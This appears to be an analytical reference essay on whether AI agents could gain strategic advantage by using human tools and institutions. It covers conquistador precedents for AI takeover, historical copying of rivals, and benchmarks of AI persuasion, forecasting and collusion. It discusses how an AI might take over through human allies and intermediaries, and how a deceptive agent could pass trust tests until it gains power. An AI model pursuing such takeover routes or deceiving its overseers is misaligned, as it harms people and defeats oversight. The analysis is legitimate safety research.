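Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution did not optimize the human brain for forecasting contests, so humans are unlikely to have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers that the limit is not biological, and that better polls and research that uses AI can improve everyone's forecasts. It claims that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from huge amounts of computation, so expert teams with fairly simple tools can reach almost all the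 achievable accuracy.

That hypothesis is reasonable, but it would be wrong if the best forecasts came from AI systems whose reasoning people could only accept or reject. The paper acknowledges that this has happened in chess, where a human teamed with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it.

Their prediction about persuasion is narrower than it may seem. They complain that one set of tests measured whether an AI could change people's beliefs, which required no sacrifice, or get them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do gladly. We can learn little from such tests about whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. But a strategist often does not need people to act against their own interests. Coalition partners usually join because they expect to gain, just as benwr's Rubik's Cube solver is paid for the work.

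### Speed, copies and permission

An agent no better than a good human team might still have an advantage if it worked faster or ran in many copies. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith agrees that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, but adds that non-human agents can form groups and use technology too. Human abilities limit a human company, and human values guide it, in ways that would not apply to a company made up entirely of AI systems.

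Carlsmith also notes that a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer chip can run about two billion cycles a second, and that software is much easier to copy and edit than a brain. The chip's rate is roughly ten million times higher, but a cycle isn't equivalent to a thought, so we can't conclude that an AI would plan that much faster. Yudkowsky guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

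Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is irrelevant to most tasks. Where it matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep overall control. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, ran a response arguing that the pair only touch on the risks of scale, since AI lets people do more things, and do them faster, than ever before. Also, unlike a strategic opponent, a reactor does not search for situations its engineers failed to anticipate. Still, people can use AI to speed up their own work and can run many copies of it. An AI agent's advantage would lie in the steps where people have to stop to confer or wait for approval.

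The stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns access. Organisations rely partly on tacit knowledge that their members have never written down, and may refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies. For complex tasks, developers may have to repeat the slow process of trial and correction in each organisation. A system also has to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their guide that an AI cannot remove such limits just by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system.

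*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a later paper they co-wrote, proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center. The distinction matters to employers because an agent that is accurate on average can still be too erratic to trust with the payroll.

A test of reliability works best on a system that isn't trying to pass it, because an agent with hidden goals could behave well until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and note that defenders can examine a system's internals. If they are right, requiring a good record is a strong safeguard, but if detection is poor, a patient agent could win people's trust by meeting that requirement. An agent could also avoid the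 test by working through a person who already has access.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is a large omission for benwr's question, since benwr counts military officers among the best human strategists. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects does not show, as they infer, that AI is like past technologies. Gradual change would give people more time to respond to a strategic agent, but it would not stop the agent from using human tools.

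### When an AI can share an augmentation

None of these writers offers a test for whether an AI can share a given augmentation. Their arguments suggest four conditions, though the list is a summary made for this reference and does not come from any of them:

- Software can operate the augmentation.
- Nobody can keep the AI out at a bearable cost.
- The AI can learn the know-how from records, without needing long practice or other people's trust.
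- The AI gains about as much from the augmentation as people do.

A database of court decisions probably meets all four conditions. A program can search it, and the decisions are already in writing. The publisher could block automated users, but that would annoy law firms that use automated assistants. An AI might gain more from the database than a lawyer does, because it can read far more of the cases.

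An AI could send letters to a senior lawyer's clients and study every past transaction, but the clients confide in her because she has kept their secrets for twenty years. The AI would have to earn similar trust, or gain indirect access to them by hiring her.

Keeping an AI from using a human tool or institution can also make it less useful to people. A bank could require every customer to appear in person, which would stop a program from opening an account directly but would also inconvenience customers who live far from a branch. A company whose rivals take fewer precautions may not want to accept that drawback. Whether an AI can use a particular tool or institution can also change over time, as when a firm writes down a method that its staff used to teach by example.

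### What sharing does to the lead

The size of the AI's gain matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human groups have a strategic capacity of 100 and an AI has 60. A new tool adds 40 to the human side.

| AI's gain from the tool | Humans | AI | Human lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| 40 | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| 60 | 140 | 120 | 20 |

By matching people's gain from the tool, the AI keeps them from pulling further ahead but does not overtake them. To overtake them with this tool alone, it would have to gain more than 80, over twice what people gained.

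The AI could also catch up in stages. If every new tool added 40 to people and 60 to the AI, the two would be level after the second tool and the AI would be ahead after the third. The result would be the same if the AI gained only 40 from each tool but improved by another 20 between tools through better training. People would lose their lead even though they had become more capable than ever.

It may also be wrong to assume by default that a tool adds the same amount to each side's capacity. If a tool made each side 40% more effective, people would go from 100 to 140 and the AI from 60 to 84, so people's lead would grow from 40 to 56 even though both sides used the tool fully. Tools that multiply the effect of money or staff might work this way, and the side that started with more of both would gain more.

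If the new tool is the AI model that the agent runs on, the model's abilities are already part of the agent's 60, and the agent's gain may be close to zero, as in the table's first row. The commenter who expected strategic agents to have a limited advantage could therefore be right for a while. His argument weakens if the agent can acquire the resources people have, or if people gain less from the model because they have to check its work.

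## Historical cases of copying a rival's tools and institutions

An AI agent that lacks the resources people have could try to acquire them, as weaker human groups have often tried to do with the resources of stronger rivals. Some copied a rival's weapons or laws, some stole its secrets, and a few took over its institutions from the inside.

### Conquest through other people's institutions

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests by small European forces in the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had defeated the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, intending to conquer it. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had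 carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and control its trade.

Kokotajlo was responding to people who assumed that a new AI, starting with almost no money or other resources, would need a godlike advantage to take over the world. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he offered a different model, in which a takeover consists mostly of convincing people to obey. A small force wins one fight, gains allies as a result, and uses them in the next. He suggests that an AI takeover might start as a conflict between two groups of humans, in which the group with AI advisers wins but the advisers end up in charge.

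The conquerors also used the governments they attacked. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor at a meeting he had promised to attend in peace, and for months used him to give the Incas orders. Neither man had to learn how to run an empire, because the people who already ran it kept working. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant noted that the Spaniards did not at first speak the local languages. They worked through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In places the Aztecs had conquered, the Spanish empire replaced the Aztec one.

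Controlling native rulers gave the Spaniards indirect access to Aztec and Inca institutions on a large scale, but the access was precarious because it depended on the ruler obeying the Spaniards and his subjects obeying him. The Aztec capital rose against the Spaniards in 1520, and they fought their way out with heavy losses. In Peru they later ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, who escaped and raised an army that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his support faded.

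Kokotajlo does not think better weapons alone explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Kokotajlo is not a historian and relied on encyclopedia articles, though he later read three books on the subject and kept his conclusions.

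Several readers objected that disease accounted for much of the Spaniards' success. The timing in Mexico only partly supports them. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1995) traces the epidemic to a Spanish expedition that landed in April 1520, sent to arrest Cortés for exceeding his orders. By then Cortés already held the emperor. Smallpox reached the capital in September or October, after the Spaniards had fled. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven them out, after a reign of only eighty days. McCaa thinks the epidemic killed a much larger share of the population than smallpox did in Europe, though less than half.

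Smallpox therefore cannot explain Cortés's early successes, but it probably helped him greatly in the final campaign. Kokotajlo plays this down because the disease also killed Cortés's allies. McCaa's sources suggest a political effect that equal losses on both sides would not cancel. Cortés wrote to Emperor Charles V, who ruled Spain, that many chieftains were dying and that people wanted him to name the successors. He had a motive to exaggerate, since he was defending appointments he had no authority to make. But if the claim is even partly true, the epidemic let an outsider choose the heads of local governments.

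The objection is stronger for Peru, where plague and civil war had already weakened the Incas when Pizarro arrived. It does not apply to Afonso, who had no plague or civil war to help him and whose enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that a tiny force beat an empire. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires at stunning speed. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native help. The people of Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades, fought Cortés when he arrived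 in September 1519 and then joined him. They gave him tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, and a refuge.

It may be more accurate, then, to say that Cortés joined a war between Mexican states and ended up in power. This makes the conquest less impressive as a feat by 500 men, but no less relevant to benwr's argument, because benwr's list of strategic skills includes persuasion and coalition building. Carballo also explains why the Tlaxcalans misjudged the bargain. In the politics they knew, a dominant city taxed its subjects but did not try to control their government or religion, whereas Spain was starting to impose direct rule. People who partnered with an AI agent might make a similar mistake if they assumed it wanted what a human partner would want.

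*Myths of military revolution* argues more generally that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states outside Europe. Afonso's conquests are consistent with this, since he took ports and left the great inland empires standing. Other expeditions failed. In a Q&A after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

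The conquistadors could claim to speak for a king, an advantage an AI agent would lack. Kokotajlo thinks this may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their audiences with the emperors. An AI agent would have to give powerful people some other reason to deal with it.

### Weapons and stolen designs

A conqueror who captures an institution can leave its staff in place, but a state that copies a rival's weapon has to pay for its own version and find people who can use it. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state or armed group can take up a new way of fighting only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

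Horowitz examines aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism, which make very different demands on those who adopt them. A carrier is enormously expensive, while a suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change whom it recruits and what it asks of them. Horowitz's theory predicts that states will look for substitutes, such as alliances, when the obstacle is money, and that fewer will adopt the innovation at all when the obstacle is organisational.

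Organisational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a sign of its flexibility. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two security researchers, argued in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, that size would be a better sign. Without an independent measure, the theory explains little, because whenever an organisation fails to adopt something, anyone can say afterwards that it was too rigid.

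An admiral who built his career on battleships may resist aircraft carriers. An AI agent might find such changes easy, because it has no career to protect and can start working in a new way as soon as it has new instructions. But an agent that works through human staff would still have to overcome their resistance.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying advanced weapons has become harder, even though globalisation and computers have made information easier to get. Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can free-ride on the leader's research. Gilli and Gilli think this advantage has largely disappeared as weapons have become more complex.

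Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. In the naval rivalry of 1890–1915, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to build fighters that could match American stealth aircraft, even though there was evidence that it may have stolen sensitive technology. In The Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli acknowledged that China had fielded weapons that seemed similar to American ones, but an aircraft can look right and still perform badly. In War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, they explain that a modern weapon needs years of testing and refinement because tiny flaws can make the whole system fail or give an enemy a way to defeat it. A country that steals a design gets the results of that testing, but not the skill to find and fix the flaws in its own version.

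Comparing two cases a century apart cannot isolate the effect of complexity, because other things also changed between them. China's difficulties in 2019 also do not show that it would never catch up. Moreover, the argument concerns some of the hardest things to build, whereas a spreadsheet is designed for strangers to use without help.

East German spying gives a better measure of the value of stolen information. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the flow of industrial information from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989, sector by sector, with changes in the gap between East and West German total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used). They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

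East Germany remained far less productive than West Germany despite two decades of successful theft. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, summarised a 2017 draft of the study and reported that West Germany was about 3.6 times as productive as East Germany at the end of the Cold War. If we combine that figure with the published estimate, West Germany would have been about 4.2 times as productive without the spying (3.6 ÷ 0.867).

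The spying nonetheless returned more than 500 times its cost, according to ITIF's summary, which puts the cost at €11 million and the gain at €5.8 billion. The summary also attributes a 41% increase in electronics productivity to espionage. These figures are better read as rough magnitudes, because the draft's estimates differ somewhat from the published ones (the overall effect was 10.3% in the draft and 13.3% in the published version).

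A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, and the effect was larger in sectors where East Germany was not too far behind. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports similar results when Glitz and Meyersson used output per worker instead of total factor productivity. The larger effect in sectors that were closer behind fits Gilli and Gilli's argument, because engineers who can almost build something already have most of the know-how that a stolen document leaves out. The fact that most of the value came from a few documents may matter more for AI. Someone had to find the useful ones among everything the informants sent, and a machine that could read all of it might do this much faster than a ministry.

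### Rebuilding institutions at home

Governments have also tried to copy the institutions that made their rivals strong. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Western powers threatened both Japan and China, and both countries could study Western tools and institutions. According to *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, Japan rapidly unified and modernised under what became the Meiji government, after centuries of political fragmentation. China had been centralised for much of its history but gradually disintegrated under the Qing dynasty.

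Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) attribute the difference between China and Japan partly to size. The Western powers brought new technology but also threatened both countries' independence. The opportunity and the threat both favour a stronger central government in a small state, but require conflicting policies in a large one. For example, a ruler with enemies on several distant frontiers might have to let provincial governors raise their own troops, which would make it harder to impose reforms on the provinces.

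Sng and Moriguchi, in *Asia's Little Divergence*, trace the Qing state's weak finances to the period before 1850. The ruler of a large territory cannot watch his officials closely, so they have more opportunity to exploit taxpayers. To limit the abuse, he has to keep taxes low and the government small. On this account, the Qing state had less to spend on reform, relative to its size, when it needed reform most.

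Size is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Egypt was much smaller than China and its attempt to modernise also failed. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, points to similar attempts by rulers in the Ottoman empire, Iran and Egypt, and argues that only Japan managed to remake its institutions, import Western technology and achieve sustained growth. With only one clear success, it is hard to tell which of Japan's peculiarities explain it. But these governments knew what they wanted to copy and could study it in detail, and most of them still could not make it work.

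Legal systems allow a comparison across more countries. A legal code is close to a pure design, since any government can translate and enact one. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) used data from 49 countries to study what determines legality, their term for how effective legal institutions are in practice. They found that how a country first received its law mattered more than its legal family, such as English common law or French civil law.

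Berkowitz and colleagues found that legal institutions were more effective in countries that had developed their own law, adapted foreign law, or had a population already familiar with the foreign law's basic principles. Countries that received foreign law without any of these advantages did worse. The comparison cannot prove that adaptation made the difference, because many countries received their law from a colonial power, which may have damaged their institutions in other ways. It is still plausible that adaptation helps, because a new bankruptcy law does little good if judges have never handled a bankruptcy and creditors do not expect courts to enforce it.

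An AI agent might avoid this difficulty by using existing courts and banks, whose judges and customers already know how they work, instead of founding its own. In this respect it would be more like Cortés, who took over a working system of tribute, than like a government that imports a legal code. Its main problem would be gaining access to these institutions, either in its own name or through a person.

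### Designs, know-how and trust

These cases suggest that designs are generally easier for a rival to copy than practical know-how, and that know-how is easier to copy than trust. East Germany's informants could send home documents, but the factories that gained most from them already had nearly the right skills. A country can train judges to apply an imported law, but the law will have little effect until people are willing to rely on the judges.

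None of the studies measured all three on a common scale, and the importance of trust is the least certain. The Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés soon after fighting him. They shared an enemy, and a common enemy can substitute for trust for as long as it remains a common enemy. An AI agent might similarly find allies among people who want its help against a rival.

It is hard to know how far this order would hold for AI, because every copier in these cases was human and could not read at machine speed or duplicate itself. Fast reading should help most with designs, which are already written down. Duplication should help most with know-how because, as Yudkowsky noted, a copied AI system keeps what the original has learned. The gap between having a design and being able to use it might therefore be much narrower for AI than for East Germany, but it would stay wide where learning depends on slow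 physical tests, as with stealth aircraft.

Neither ability does much to win trust, and duplication might make trust more fragile. A thousand copies of an agent could share one reputation, so if one copy broke an agreement, people might refuse to deal with any of them. A human outsider can marry into a ruling family, put up his own property as security, or be imprisoned for fraud, and each of these gives a partner some reason to rely on him. An AI agent could not easily offer these assurances itself, so it might have to persuade a person to offer them on its behalf.

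## Experiments on AI systems using human tools and strategic skills

Researchers have measured how persuasive AI systems are and tested whether they can operate office software, forecast events, bargain and run simulated companies. Persuasiveness matters when an AI agent needs a person to vouch for it. The test results have been uneven. In studies first published in June 2026, AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, but the best AI agent failed to finish about four out of five long office tasks.

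### Operating office software

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do long tasks on a computer. It contains 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agent looks at screenshots of a real desktop and works with ordinary programs, such as spreadsheets and video editors, and with realistic copies of websites for email, banking and team chat.

In one task the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the guidelines, finds the receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and enters everything in an old reimbursement portal. The instructions leave out some of the employee's details, so the agent has to find them in an earlier report. A new email arrives halfway through and changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, and the agent is supposed to notice this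 and ask. (A program plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 13.0%. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. The new tasks are possible, since two people worked through each one from start to finish before the researchers accepted it, but this check does not give a human success rate.

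The 20.6% is binary accuracy, which counts a task only if the agent earns full marks on it. Opus 4.8's partial accuracy, the average mark over all 108 tasks, was 54.8%. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a later system for running agents on long tasks, defines both measures.

A later result of 72.6% on the same benchmark uses partial scoring, so it should be compared with the earlier partial score of 54.8%, not with the fifth of tasks that agents fully completed. Even partial scores may not be comparable if the agents had different tools. For example, the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* can type commands directly to the computer as well as click on things, while most of the official baselines reportedly do not use direct commands.

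Agents did worse as the tasks got longer. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and handed in results without checking them. They seldom failed because they could not find the right button. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took up less than 7% of their activity. These weaknesses matter for strategy because a strategist has to change plans as events change, and an agent that overlooks an email about a travel claim may well overlook a competitor's announcement.

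The work was also expensive. Opus 4.8's best run cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed (72.4 ÷ 0.206), and someone would still have to check which tasks it had completed.

AI agents don't have to use tools the way people do. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on writing code, changing files directly and similar methods, and relatively little on menus and buttons. This worked well when a program had a structured interface but less well when an important constraint appeared only on the screen. Some agents also did damage. One uploaded a software project as instructed but included a secret access key that was in one of the files. Repeated mistakes of that kind could expose an agent that was trying to hide its plans.

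Task length is a smaller obstacle in software work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, estimates the length of task that a model can complete on half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. But these are mostly software tasks, in which an agent can often run its code to see whether it works. An agent filing an expense claim gets no such feedback until somebody rejects the claim. METR's estimate is therefore little evidence of how well a model would handle a takeover bid. METR and XLANG Lab also tested different models, so their results aren't directly comparable.

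### Predicting events

Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the top performers in forecasting contests, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Researchers often grade a forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

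The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters on a changing set of questions. It converts Brier scores into an index on which perfect foresight earns 100% and answering "50%" every time earns 50%. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*. FRI had already published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026.

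Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, has criticized FRI's comparison of AI systems with human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. To compare forecasters who answered questions in different years, FRI must use a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable as the human results age. An earlier piece, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, notes that the questions with known answers mostly had the shortest time horizons. These are good objections, although the company has a commercial reason to raise them.

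AI systems have also beaten people who were competing at the same time. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building it. Hindustan Times notes, however, that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the questions look only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches.

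Metaculus runs a more demanding contest between bots and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored the teams so that zero meant a tie and a negative score meant the professionals did better. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the next season, when the professionals' lead was again much too small to be statistically significant.

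Nine of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots up to a point. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, worse than the team of ten bots. But a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08, because most of them were not very good.

Accurate forecasts help a strategist only if they lead to better decisions. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 World Cup matches and place a virtual $100 bet on each. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Luck has a large effect on 104 bets, so ranking the models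 by return is weak evidence of skill. The spread does show that agents with nearly the same forecasts can make quite different decisions.

A market price is a human institution's forecast, and anyone who can read it can use it. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some of its questions, and Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that no entrant, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. An AI agent can therefore use the price to improve its forecasts with almost no effort, but so can its opponents.

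The bigger gap is on conditional questions, which make up most of a strategist's plan. "Will our competitor cut prices?" is an ordinary forecasting question, while "If we cut ours first, will the competitor follow?" is a conditional one. When FRI tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at FRI still thought in November 2026 that AI was behind top superforecasters on conditionals, though they would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. They are preparing a better test.

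Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events. So far it hasn't, although forecasting bots went from a clear defeat to near parity in under a year. Even with equal accuracy, AI could produce more forecasts for the same time and money. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, whereas FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, quotes ten minutes and a few dollars. An organisation that can afford to ask a thousand questions instead of one may plan better even if each answer is no more accurate, but this advantage is also open to people, who can buy the AI forecasts themselves.

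### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect of persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

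| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of human persuaders (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations in their careers.

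Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters copy the AI. For eight hours, 43 of them used a coaching tool that showed how the researchers had instructed the AI, which of their own past conversations had worked, and what the AI would have said at any point in them. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily have been chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

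This is a rare direct test of whether people can copy an AI's strategy. The debaters understood what the AI was doing well enough to imitate it, but they could not do it fast enough. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

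Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. So the AI's advantage came at least partly from the quantity of information it gave, and a strategist willing to be inaccurate would lose little persuasiveness, at least in a short conversation with a stranger.

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassing firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. Its 18 canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about earlier tests also applies here, because giving up part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends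 beyond stated beliefs to donations.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Persuasion that fades within months could still secure a one-time decision, such as a director's agreement to a merger, but keeping an ally would require a longer-lasting effect.

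Each conversation also had only one persuader, so no rival answered the AI's arguments. The participants were strangers who were willing to sit through the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that a friend or doctor may have an influence that a stranger lacks.

### Bargaining and alliances

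Persuasion is easier to measure than coalition building, where potential partners have their own goals and can ally with someone else. The best-known test of AI coalition building is still Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy against people in an online league. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to win, but the rules don't force them to keep their promises.

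*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reported that Meta's Cicero scored far above the average human player. Cicero combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planning program that predicted what the other players would do. Its opponents were planning too, which makes this test closer to benwr's definition than most newer ones. But Cicero had the same armies and standing as every other player, whereas an AI agent in the real world would have to persuade people to negotiate with it. Every player also knew in advance which goals would end the game.

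More recent work has often had AI systems negotiate with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then faced one another. Warm negotiators tended to get better results, much as research on human negotiation would suggest, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some used tricks specific to AI, such as messages designed to make the other model reveal its instructions. Because the AI negotiators faced only each other, the competition did not measure how any of them would fare against an experienced human negotiator.

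### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. The models had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but making them sensibly for a long time is hard. The better models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and they rarely recovered. The failure rates of these older models matter less than how they failed, because the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* lost track of their work in similar ways a year later.

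Competitors make a business harder to run, and Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, put language models in a market that has some. In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the total amount determines the price for everyone. In their version, a firm can also invest to lower its costs. If firm i produces qᵢ at a unit cost of wᵢ and invests bᵢ, its profit is

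(price − wᵢ) × qᵢ − bᵢ,

and the price falls as total production rises.

A simpler example shows why each firm is tempted to raise its output, even though both would earn more if they held back. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each produces 25, the price is 50 and each earns 1,250. Either firm could then raise its output to 37.5 and earn about 1,406 at the other's expense. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own output, each produces about 33 and earns only about 1,111.

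Deshpande and Jacobson told the models their own past decisions and the resulting prices and profits, but not the formula behind the market. Some opponents always produced the Nash amount, and others chose whatever would have been best given the previous results. The models, GPT-4 especially, made near-optimal decisions against both. When they played each other, they produced less than the Nash amount and kept prices high without communicating. Prices sometimes reached 200% of the Nash level, according to the paper's list of findings, but the abstract has "200% above", which would be three times the Nash level instead of twice.

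The models had found a way for rivals to cooperate without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. This should worry people who hope to play hostile AI agents off against one another. But the researchers easily broke the collusion by making a few of the largest firms always choose their best response, which returned prices to the competitive level. The models were also competing against programs, in a market with a single product and fixed rules, so they could not invent a new product or sue, as a human manager might have done.

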